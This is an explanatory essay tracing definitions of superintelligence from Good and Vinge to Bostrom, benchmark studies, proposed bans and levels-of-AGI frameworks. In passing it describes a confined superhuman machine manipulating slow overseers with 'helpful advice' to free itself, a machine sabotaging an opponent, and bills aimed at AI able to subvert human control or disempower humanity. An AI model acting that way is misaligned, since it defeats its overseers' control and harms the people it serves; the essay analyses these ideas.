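# Defining superintelligence: from "smarter than any human" to the physical limits of computation

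## Where the word comes from and the terms needed

A superintelligence is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually all domains of ...". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the definition its usual form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Grace (2014) quotes it in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a guide to the book. A superintelligence could be a computer program, a network of machines or a biologically enhanced brain, though most people who use the word today are thinking of artificial intelligence.

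This definition sets only a lower bound. A machine clearly better than the best human scientists, managers and novelists would probably qualify, and so would a computer the size of a solar system, powered by the entire output of its star. The second machine could exceed the first in raw computing power by a far larger factor than the first exceeds a human brain, yet both would be called superintelligences. A claim about what "a superintelligence" could do may therefore be true of one and false of the other.

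### From "ultraintelligent" to "superintelligent"

The idea of superintelligence predates its definition. Wilks (2019) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do". Turing expected people to feel "greatly humbled" even if they kept the power to switch the machine off.

The British statistician I. J. Good came closer to describing a scale in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would probably produce the latent intelligence of a human baby, and spending a small percentage more would produce "the baby Newton and better". People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

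Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He chose that threshold because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses every human at every such activity can design better machines than any human can. Those machines can design better ones still, and Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". The argument doesn't require such broad ability, since a machine that was better than every engineer at designing machines would start the same process even if it could not write a passable sonnet.

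Good needed only a lower bound, because once a machine had crossed it, people would no longer decide how much further the improvement went. He declined to describe machines beyond that bound, writing that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Good thought the threshold lay close to ordinary human ability. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good conceded that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that spending twice as much would produce an ultraintelligent one. He offered no calculation for this. The only large number he gave for such a machine was a guess at its value to humanity, which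 doesn't measure its intelligence. Another writer had valued the economist J. M. Keynes at 100,000 million pounds or more to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he admitted that the value might be negative.

Good's 1962 essay discusses an upper limit on intelligence, mostly in passing. He considered whether machines might stop short of gifted humans. They would retrieve information, translate, and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the music and poetry would be uninspired. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. In an endnote, he raised a more general worry that a brain, real or artificial, might become impossible to organise beyond a certain number of neurons, much as firms and countries can grow too large. He preferred more mundane explanations for why people are not cleverer,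 such as that a bigger head would make the body top-heavy, which is no obstacle to a machine.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, distinguished between kinds of superhuman intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that people could not keep a superhuman machine safely confined. If you were confined to your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, he wrote, then over years of your own time you would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. At that ratio, one week for the masters is about 19,000 years for the prisoner. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for this kind of advantage, in which a human-equivalent mind runs fast.

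"Strong superhumanity" would be something more than a higher clock speed. Vinge admitted that he could not describe it precisely, and offered a comparison: take a dog's mind and run it very fast. Would a thousand years of a dog's life add up to any human insight? He evidently expected the answer no, unless someone also rewired the dog. The example makes it plausible that speed cannot make up for every deficiency in a mind. It leaves open whether human minds are deficient in a similar way, and Vinge did not argue that they are. (Some later writers use the same adjectives differently. In the AI Alignment Forum's *Superintelligence* a "strong" superintelligence is one whose design does not follow the human brain, and a "weak" one grows out of human beings, for example through brain scanning.)

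"Superintelligence" replaced Good's word. Vinge used it in passing, and a few years later Bostrom made it a defined term. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence was conscious and what it was made of, allowing a digital computer, networked computers or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but in his view they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The distinction is not entirely firm, because networked computers are also a group. Good had noticed in 1962 that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. Bostrom's 2014 book included collective superintelligence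 (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*), a system of many smaller intellects, as one of three forms, alongside minds that think faster and minds that think better.

Bostrom (2009) reworded the definition again in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as the later book. Each version has a margin (how far the system must exceed humans), a comparison group (which humans it must exceed) and a breadth (the range of tasks).

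| Text | Margin | Comparison group | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "far surpass" | any man, however clever | all intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 1998 | "much smarter" | the best human brains | practically every field |
| Bostrom, 2009 | "vastly outperforms" | the best human brains | every significant cognitive domain |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | "greatly exceeds" | humans | virtually all domains of interest |

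None of the definitions from this half century gives a number for how far the machine must surpass humans. The comparison group changed despite the similar phrasing, because the 2014 wording drops "the best" and, read literally, allows comparison with an average person. Later definitions also weakened Good's "all" to "practically every" and "virtually all", presumably so that one unusual human talent would not disqualify a machine that was far ahead in everything else.

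### Intelligence, AGI and ASI

In this literature, intelligence means how well a system reaches goals across many domains (fields of activity such as chess, chemistry or negotiation). Bostrom used the word in 2009 for the whole "panoply of cognitive capacities", including creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book-learning. Intelligence in this sense does not depend on what the system experiences, or on whether it reaches its goals the way a person would.

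Superintelligence also means much more than a high score on an intelligence test. These tests have a maximum score, so they are useless for comparing anything that reaches it. In 1993, Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test then in existence, though few people would have called that combination superintelligent.

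Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that performs at about human level across most cognitive tasks. "General" distinguishes it from a program that does one thing very well, such as a chess engine. "Human level" is harder to define. Grace points out that it can mean matching a human at any price or at a human's price, and the two have very different economic consequences. A test based on the share of human jobs replaced is also unreliable, because almost everyone once worked in farming and farm machinery might therefore qualify as AGI.

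Uneven machine abilities add a further complication. If AGI must equal humans at every mental skill, then by the time the first system's weakest skill reaches human level, it will be far better than humans at many of the others. Grace remarks that such a machine may look less "human-level" than "very super-human". The boundary between AGI and what comes next is therefore likely to be blurred, with the same system falling on different sides of it for different tasks.

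The stage after AGI is artificial superintelligence (ASI), a machine that is superintelligent across all fields and not only in one. The word "artificial" excludes enhanced human brains, which both Vinge and Bostrom considered a possible route to superintelligence. Bostrom expected getting from AGI to superintelligence to take much less time than reaching AGI, because a human-level machine could work on improving itself. His prediction covers how soon a machine would become superintelligent, but not where its improvement would stop.

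### Operations and orders of magnitude

Computing power is measured in operations per second, where an operation is one elementary step of computation. The same measure is applied by analogy to brains. Different writers count different steps as operations. A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. A bit erasure resets a single binary digit. Physicists working on the ultimate limits of computers count changes from one distinguishable quantum state to another. One multiplication takes many bit-level steps, so a figure in operations per second means little unless the reader knows which kind of operation it counts.

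Bostrom's 1998 estimate for the human brain is a convenient example, looseness included. He took 10¹¹ neurons (a 1 followed by eleven zeros, or a hundred billion), gave each about 5,000 connections, and assumed that each connection carried about 100 signals a second at 5 bits a signal. Multiplied out:

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ "ops", although he had calculated bits of signalling per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had instead compared the retina with computer programs that detect edges in images, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and arrived at 10¹⁴.

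The two answers differ by a factor of a thousand, or three orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Gaps of this size are routine in the subject. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where a minority of the participants thought the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers could have fallen short by as much as ten orders of magnitude. When estimates range from a factor of a thousand to a factor of ten billion, there is no point in arguing over whether a figure should be twice as high.

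Orders of magnitude also suit quantities that grow by repeated doubling. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings. Bostrom assumed that computer speed doubled every 12 to 18 months. At that rate, the best supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. The thousandfold difference between the two estimates for the brain moved the date by only 11 to 16 years.

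A count of operations shows how much computing is available, but how much ability that computing produces depends on the design of the mind using it, as Vinge's accelerated dog was meant to suggest. Good suspected that the brain performs far more "binary operations per second" than a computer of reliable parts would need, because neurons fail and the brain must use some of its capacity for redundancy. He also noted an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person, and added that some whales might be ultraintelligent.

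### The word today

Forecasters and AI laboratories now use "superintelligence" for a stage they expect or hope to reach, and some of them specify a margin over human ability. Others use the word with no threshold. On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that all United States documents would replace "artificial" with "super", which he called "much more accurate" (Jira, 2026, *Trump says he's renaming AI to 'super intelligence'*). He objected that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake (Nwafor, 2026, *UNGA*). Under the new usage, "super intelligence" would cover any AI system, including a spam filter, as well as the machines Good had in mind.

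The word "superintelligence" leaves open where superintelligence begins and how far it can go. A usable definition has to specify which humans a system must outperform, on which tasks, and by what margin. It also has to specify how far performance can improve beyond that point before the laws of physics, or the tasks themselves, leave nothing more to gain.

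## What "better than every human" leaves open

Testing whether a machine is superintelligent first requires six choices: the comparison group, the range of tasks, the margin by which the machine must win, the tools and time the humans get, how much the machine may spend, and how often it must succeed. Good's and Bostrom's definitions don't specify the last three. Reasonable people can choose differently on any of the six and reach opposite verdicts on the same machine.

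### Which humans

In 2017 researchers tested CheXNet, a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, against four radiologists. It did better than three of them but worse than the best one. It was also far ahead of the general population, because hardly anyone can read a chest X-ray. Suppose that only one radiologist in the world can still beat some later program, and that she retires. The phrase "better than every human" leaves open whether the program then qualifies, even though its code hasn't changed.

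People differ so much at any kind of mental work that there is no single "human level", according to *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*.

Even with the group fixed, "better than every human" has two meanings. Write m(t) for the machine's score on task t, and h(t) for the score of some person h. The phrase can mean that the machine beats each person at most things:

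for every person h, m(t) > h(t) on most tasks t

It can also mean that, at most things, the machine beats whoever is best at them:

on most tasks t, m(t) > h(t) for every person h

A machine that beats the champion at most tasks also beats each individual at most tasks, but the reverse does not follow. If 100 fields each have a different champion, and a machine exactly matches the champion in every field, then nobody can equal the machine in more than one field. It therefore beats each person in at least 99 fields, but it beats the champion in none.

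That machine is probably a superintelligence by Bostrom's 2014 wording, since it greatly exceeds an ordinary human in almost everything, but not by his 1998 wording, which requires it to be much smarter than "the best human brains" in practically every field. *Keep the Future Human* classifies a machine like this as "full" AGI, while noting that no single human has intelligence of this kind and that only a large collection of top experts would. It reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outperform humanity's collective expertise.

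### Which tasks, and how many of them

A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any unaided person, and a good chess engine beats every grandmaster. Hardly anyone would call either a superintelligence, because the word requires a lead in "virtually all" domains. But someone has to decide what counts as one domain. Multiplication, long division and compound interest could be three domains or one. A chess engine usually needs retraining to play a new variant, and it can't play flick chess, in which players flick the pieces across the board. The engine is therefore superhuman at board games if chess is treated as a fair sample of them, but not if each variant is counted separately, because there are a great many it can't play at all.

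The people who draw up these lists tend to list things that people do. Humans are unusually good at recognising faces and learning human languages. A machine might fall short of "virtually all" because it lacks a few such skills, even if it doesn't need them. The best early chess programs probably judged positions less well than the grandmasters they beat, but they won by searching far more moves.

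"Virtually all" is vague as well. A machine that beats every human in 95 out of 100 domains passes at a threshold of 90% and fails at 99%. It also matters which five domains are missing. A machine that could do everything except arrange flowers would be very different from one that could do everything except plan more than a day ahead.

This is a practical problem because the abilities of today's systems are so uneven. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual puzzles, five each of 17 kinds, such as counting the loops in a tangle or the separate regions of a drawing. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved nine, and failed every puzzle in 11 of the 17 kinds. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which does very well on reasoning and coding leaderboards, solved three. Three people averaged 96%. That is a tiny sample, but the lowest score was 94%, so a larger one would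 hardly close the gap. These models would look superhuman on a list of tasks weighted towards mathematics and programming, but badly impaired on one weighted towards looking carefully at pictures.

### What the machine may spend

In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles that people mostly find easy. Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, average about 64%. By these scores o3 was better than a typical human, but it attempted each puzzle 1,024 times and used about 57 million tokens (fragments of text, most of them shorter than a word) per puzzle. Each puzzle cost around $3,000, compared with about $5 for a person to solve one.

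By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was scoring about 90% on the same benchmark for roughly $12 a puzzle, less than a hundredth of the price a year earlier but still more than a person would cost. A verdict of "better than humans at a human's price" can therefore change within months even if the machine's answers hardly improve. Someone who ignores cost would have given o3 credit a year or more before someone who requires the machine to cost no more than a human.

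If the purpose is to anticipate danger or discovery, a strict cost limit could exclude achievements that matter. A cure for cancer would still be superhuman work if it cost a billion dollars in electricity. Comparing a machine's cost with a human wage is more useful for predicting when machines will replace workers.

### How often it has to succeed

After Go programs had overtaken the best professionals, people found odd strategies that let amateurs of intermediate strength reliably beat some of these programs. In ordinary games the programs were better than every human, so whether they count as "better" depends on whether we judge them by their usual performance or their worst.

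In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google set out to measure the second. They begin by contrasting AI's recent mathematical results on the Navier–Stokes problem and the generalised Riemann hypothesis with its failures on questions that need no expertise. One question in their exam shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

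The researchers chose the questions to expose embarrassing AI failures. They kept a question only if it was easy to explain, ordinary people could solve it, a failure would look absurd, and at least one of five models answered it wrongly at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants of each question by changing names, reordering clauses or altering the picture, and again kept only those that some model had failed. Four people attempted each original question, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than three solved. They also removed questions that were ambiguous or faulty. That left 544 questions in 136 families of four, with pictures in 316 of the questions.

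Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The usual score is the share of answers that are right. The stricter score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, sixteen correct answers in a row. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For six correct answers this is 15/15, or 1. For five it is 5/15, or a third. The authors multiply the results for the four questions, so one slip in 24 answers cuts the score for that family from 1 to a third.

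| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all sixteen tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the stricter measure. All five got at least one answer right in every family, so they were not missing whole skills. When one of the twelve best models failed anywhere in a family, it usually had trouble with only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. Not all the failures were random, since about half of the shortfall across the 18 models came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. In one family, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant but little trouble with the others,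 which were nearly identical.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction (31%) or miscounting objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 classified the errors and was also one of the models tested, which could have biased the result, but a Google model that repeated the classification found a similar share, 72%. The share is high partly because 58% of the questions include a picture. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a riddle, or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that the authors had changed.

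When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions. More reasoning effort can therefore make a model much more reliable at symbolic work while barely improving its performance on vision questions.

The questions were chosen because models had failed them, so these scores don't measure how often AI fails easy questions in general. The models used to choose the questions were mostly older ones. Of the 18 models tested, 16 came out after the questions had been written.

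A single human rater got 90.8% of the final set's original questions right, and all twelve of the best models beat that on a single try. The comparison favours the humans, because the final set excludes every question that more than one of the four raters missed. Before those questions were removed, the raters scored 80.3%. People were weakest on mathematics, rule-following and reasoning, and strongest on pictures, while the models showed the opposite pattern. For example, a logic puzzle that defeats many people is usually trivial for the models, but many models fail to count the objects in a photograph, which people can usually do easily.

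The researchers never gave people the sixteen-in-a-row test. If a rater had an independent 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly, the chance of getting all sixteen right would be 0.908¹⁶, or about 21%. If a rater who solved one question in a family always solved the rest, it would be about 91%. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between. Claude Opus 5.5, which did about as well as the raters on a single try, scored 63%. So GPT-6.2 Astra, at 92.4%, may well be more consistent than a typical person on these questions. Requiring near-perfect reliability disqualifies every current model and would probably disqualify most humans too.

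Opus scored low partly because safety filters blocked 1.6% of its responses, which lowered its score on the strict measure by 4.4 points. Kelly and colleagues count blocked responses as failures, which is reasonable for a customer who needs an answer. But a blocked response isn't evidence for or against the model's intelligence.

### What the humans may use

The raters in that study worked with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad and could not use a calculator, a search engine or copy and paste. They typically spent about a minute on a question. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three of the four raters added or left out a letter. The raters would probably have caught many such mistakes if they had checked their answers. With a text editor and ten minutes per question, people might well outscore most of the twelve models that beat them.

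Combining the raters' answers would change the result too. Each original question in the final set was solved by at least three of the four raters, so a majority vote would have scored 100%, beating GPT-6.2 Astra, which outscores one hurried person on this exam. The selection process guarantees that 100%, so it doesn't show how people would do on fresh questions.

The models had no tools either. A few lines of code would have prevented some of their errors in sorting and reversing text, just as a calculator would have helped the humans.

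Whether a machine is "better than every human" depends on what tools and how much time people are allowed. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any unaided human, but no better than a human with a calculator. If people may use the machine being tested, it can hardly ever beat them by much, because they can copy its answers. The comparison therefore has to be with humans who don't have that machine, but it's much less obvious whether they may use last year's model. Time matters too, because most of what people admire in human thought took months or years, and a one-minute test leaves it out.

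### How far ahead

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. If better means winning the match, Deep Blue was better than every human. A stricter standard requires a superintelligence to "vastly outperform" the best human brains, and Deep Blue fell far short of that even within chess, since it played about as well as today's best grandmasters. Modern chess engines meet both standards.

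The size of a lead also depends on how one measures it. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time and a human rater 90.8%, a modest lead of seven percentage points. But the model made about a quarter as many mistakes, with an error rate of 2.2% against the rater's 9.2%. The model therefore does not "greatly exceed" the rater if the phrase means a large difference in scores, but it may if the phrase refers to the number of errors.

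Tasks that people already do almost perfectly leave very little headroom (the gap between the best human performance and the best performance possible). No machine can score more than 100% on this exam, so none could lead the average rater by more than 9.2 points. If "vastly outperforms" had to hold in every domain separately, a few easy domains would disqualify any conceivable machine. Some later definitions replace "vastly" with a number, which specifies how large the lead must be but not what to measure.

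### The wording of bills and public statements

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The statement described superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This standard is demanding in whom AI must outperform, by how much, and on how many tasks, and few people would say that any existing system meets it.

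Legislators have mostly set a lower threshold. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Its definition of superintelligence requires an AI to "match or exceed" human performance across "most domains or tasks", whereas Good and Bostrom both required it to be far ahead. The AI must also be able to work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments and potentially be able to modify itself to get around human control, as Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* paraphrases the last condition. The definition's vagueness would do limited harm, because the definition would not make anyone a criminal. The bill would set up a testing programme to assess how close systems are to superintelligence, and the government would draw up options for responding, including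 nationalisation.

Much more depends on the wording in a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for violations. The ban covers any system that can "match or exceed" what humans can do mentally across "a broad range" of fields or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Calculators and chess engines would remain legal because their abilities are too narrow. The imaginary machine that equals every specialist but surpasses none would be illegal, because matching is enough. Whether the ban covers a commercial model such as GPT-6.2 Astra would depend on how a court interprets the rest of the definition.

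| Choice | Wording in the summary | Reading that bans the model | Reading that permits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | "human" | an average adult | the best expert in each field |
| Tasks | "a broad range" | mathematics, coding, writing, short questions | long projects and careful visual work as well |
| Margin | "match or exceed" | equality is enough | none: equality is enough |
| Tools and time | not specified | pen, paper and a minute | a computer, colleagues and a month |
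| Cost | not specified | any | no more than a human wage |
| Reliability | not specified | right on most tries | right every time |

The ban would cover products already on sale under the permissive readings of "human" and "broad range", but might cover nothing yet built under the strict ones. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but that doesn't settle which ones it would ban. The margin is the only choice that the sponsors' summary makes clear, and it would make a machine exactly as capable as a human illegal. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both described a ban on AI that "exceeds" human cognition, which would leave that machine legal.

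The bill also bans any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, whether or not it matches human performance on anything else. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the British campaign group ControlAI, uses only this kind of test. It defines a superintelligence as an AI that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced it in Parliament as a private member's bill. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that such bills very rarely become law.

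ControlAI's definition avoids having to choose which humans and tasks to compare against, but it describes something other than superior intelligence. A program that did nothing except break into military networks could qualify, while a system that outclassed every living mathematician might not. The definition is also hard to test, because nobody can safely let a system try to neutralise the army. The bill therefore regulates "precursor" skills that testers can examine separately, such as hacking, manipulating people and acquiring money.

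Governments have not agreed on what superintelligence means. In January 2026 the British minister Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that its definition was still under debate, as was whether anyone could achieve it (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In the United States, President Trump followed his United Nations speech with an executive order that makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). In December some agencies were still using "AI", and Giella (*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026) found continuing confusion about what the new term means.

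The renaming could matter in court. According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI, judges in many jurisdictions give legal terms their ordinary meaning, which may differ from the one experts have in mind. If official documents call every chatbot a super intelligence, a law that uses the term without defining it could apply to chatbots.

### When a vague word is good enough

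In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers can build a dangerous intelligence without being able to define it. They compare intelligence to fire, which burns people whether or not they know chemistry, and which humans were lighting long before they understood combustion. They treat "intelligence" as a label for something real that nobody yet understands well. Over thirty years humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees none, a difference that would remain however intelligence was defined.

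This is a good reply to the claim that an undefined danger must be imaginary, because some cases are clear. A machine that did world-class research in every science, thousands of times faster than the best human scientists, would count as superintelligent under almost any combination of the six choices. People can ask whether such a machine is possible, or whether they should fear it, without first deciding how many mistakes it may make on simple tasks such as counting coffee mugs.

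The reply is weaker near the boundary, where today's systems are. People agree on what counts as a fire, but not on whether a model counts as superintelligent if it helps to settle famous problems in mathematics but can't reliably count the loops in a tangle. This makes forecasts hard to compare. If one forecaster expects superintelligence in 2027 and another in 2035, they may disagree about how fast AI is improving, or they may expect the same machines in the same years and give them different names. Until both specify which humans AI must outperform, on which tasks and how reliably, later events can't show which of them was right.

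Criminal law can't rest on an intuitive grasp of superintelligence, because a company has to know before it trains a model whether doing so could send its engineers to prison. Fire safety rules likewise specify measurable quantities, such as the temperature at which a liquid's vapour will ignite and how many minutes a door must hold back flames.

Precise definitions also carry risks, because a law may use a measurable proxy that stops tracking what the law is meant to control. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* gives the example of American export controls in the 1990s, which defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, and officials had to revise the number six times in ten years.

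## Definitions that state a margin or a series of levels

Researchers have tried to define where superintelligence begins, some by ranking named levels of ability and others by stating a number. Each definition specifies a few of the things that "better than every human" leaves open, but whoever applies it must still decide the rest.

### From infrahuman to optimal

Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent*, a reference page last updated in 2016, ranks a machine's performance within a single domain. An infrahuman machine does worse than most people. A par-human machine does about as well as most people, though with different strengths. A weakly superhuman machine usually beats everyone and always beats most people. A strongly superhuman machine always beats everyone by a "significant margin". An optimal machine performs as well as possible.

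Computer chess passed through most of these stages. In 1966 programs could do nothing that a human master couldn't. By the early 1990s a program on a home computer matched a strong amateur, and by 2006 the best programs always beat people. A good player could still occasionally spot a better move than the program's, so a human and a computer together were stronger than the computer alone. Around 2016 that advantage was disappearing.

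Once people can no longer improve on a machine in this way, it is "efficient" relative to them. Yudkowsky applies the idea to beliefs as well as plans. Even a superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but no person should be able to say that its estimate is probably 10% too low, because the machine would already have corrected for that. He compares this to the stock market, where you can doubt that Microsoft's share price is right but still can't predict, without inside information, that it will rise 20% in six months. For plans, efficiency means that nobody can think of one that would serve the machine's goals better than the one it chose.

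A machine can be superhuman without being efficient. The Go programs that lost to amateurs who used odd strategies are an example, because people could predict their mistakes.

Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as a machine that is either strongly superhuman or "at least 'optimal'" in every cognitive domain. The second option covers domains like tic-tac-toe, where players who know the game always draw, so no machine, however intelligent, can beat a careful child. Yudkowsky adds that a machine with a strong goal of winning a real-world game might sabotage its opponent, because the real world allows many more actions than marking one of nine squares.

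This solves the problem for tasks that leave no room to do better than people, but not for tasks that leave very little. On Humanity's First Exam, the 2026 Google test made of questions that people find easy, a machine that scored 99.9% would not be optimal, and on most readings it would not be ahead of a 91% human by a wide margin. A strict reading of the definition would therefore disqualify it. Wording such as "so close to optimal that nobody could notice the difference" would probably fix this.

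The definition names the comparison group (every human, and for efficiency every group of humans) and the tasks (all cognitive domains), but it gives no number for the margin. Efficiency partly makes up for that because sceptics can test it. One person who reliably predicts the machine's errors shows that it isn't efficient, although failed attempts can't prove that it is. Testing the machine's plans is harder because the tester has to know its goal. For example, a chess program that loses on purpose to keep a beginner interested looks inefficient to anyone who assumes its goal is to win.

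### Percentiles of skilled adults

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses percentiles instead of Yudkowsky's adjectives. Its "levels of AGI", developed at Google DeepMind, rate a system by how well it performs compared with people and, separately, by whether it does one clearly defined task or a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Level | Performance | Example at one task | Name if general |
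|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | Emerging AGI |
| 2 | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Competent AGI |
| 3 | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | Expert AGI |
| 4 | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Exceptional AGI |
| 5 | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence |

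In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT a level 1 general system. It already wrote short essays and simple code at level 2, but a general system's rating depends on the minimum level it reaches across most tasks.

The term "skilled adults" partly specifies which humans a system is compared with. A system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are fluent in English, and a program that reads X-rays would be compared with radiologists, not with the general population.

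Percentiles rank people but don't measure the distance between them. In a profession with a million members, the 99th percentile is about the 10,000th best person, so level 4 covers everyone from that person up to the world champion. Level 5 starts just above the champion and has no upper limit, so it includes both a machine that is slightly better than every human at most tasks and a computer the size of a solar system.

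Even the lower boundary of level 5 is less clear than "100% of humans" suggests. Deep Blue and AlphaGo both won matches against the world's top players, yet Morris and colleagues put them at level 4. They describe their placements as approximate, but apparently require more than one match win for level 5.

They also point out that a superintelligence might have abilities that no person has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. A machine that has any success at such a task outperforms every human, so the comparison doesn't measure how good the machine is.

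Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks in their framework, say which are compulsory, or set the share that a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably not 100%, since individual people aren't good at everything either. They suggest deciding case by case whether the people a system is compared with may use AI tools. For example, it would be more informative to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none.

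They propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. If testers find ordinary tasks that a system can't do, it hasn't reached the level. If it passes most of the benchmark, including the new tasks, they can treat it as having reached the level for practical purposes, assuming that any remaining failures are too unusual to matter. A follow-up from Google, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), begins to fill in the task list with a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. The taxonomy is less useful for recognising a superintelligence, whose lead may come largely from things people can't do.

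### Twice the gap between the best and the median

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, measures a machine's lead against the differences among humans. Its *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines several milestones this way. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times faster and runs in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher at the same company. The definition of ASI extends this comparison to every cognitive task, using the best and the median professional in each field.

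This measure has the advantage of adjusting to the field. The more the best people in a profession outperform ordinary ones, the larger the lead the machine needs.

But the April 2025 text states the margin in three ways. Suppose the best professional is 8 times as good as the median, which is three doublings.

| Wording | Calculation | Lead over the best human | Lead over the median |
|---|---|---|---|
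| "2 doublings more" | 3 + 2 = 5 doublings | 32 times | 256 times |
| "2x greater in log space" | 2 × 3 = 6 doublings | 64 times | 512 times |
| "2x better" | 2 × 8 | 16 times | 128 times |

"Log space" means counting the gap in doublings instead of ordinary units. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the wordings about doublings and log space for SIAR, as if they were equivalent, and "2x better" for ASI. If the best is g doublings above the median, the three versions put the machine ahead of the best human by factors of

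2^(g+2), 2^(2g) and 2^(g+1)

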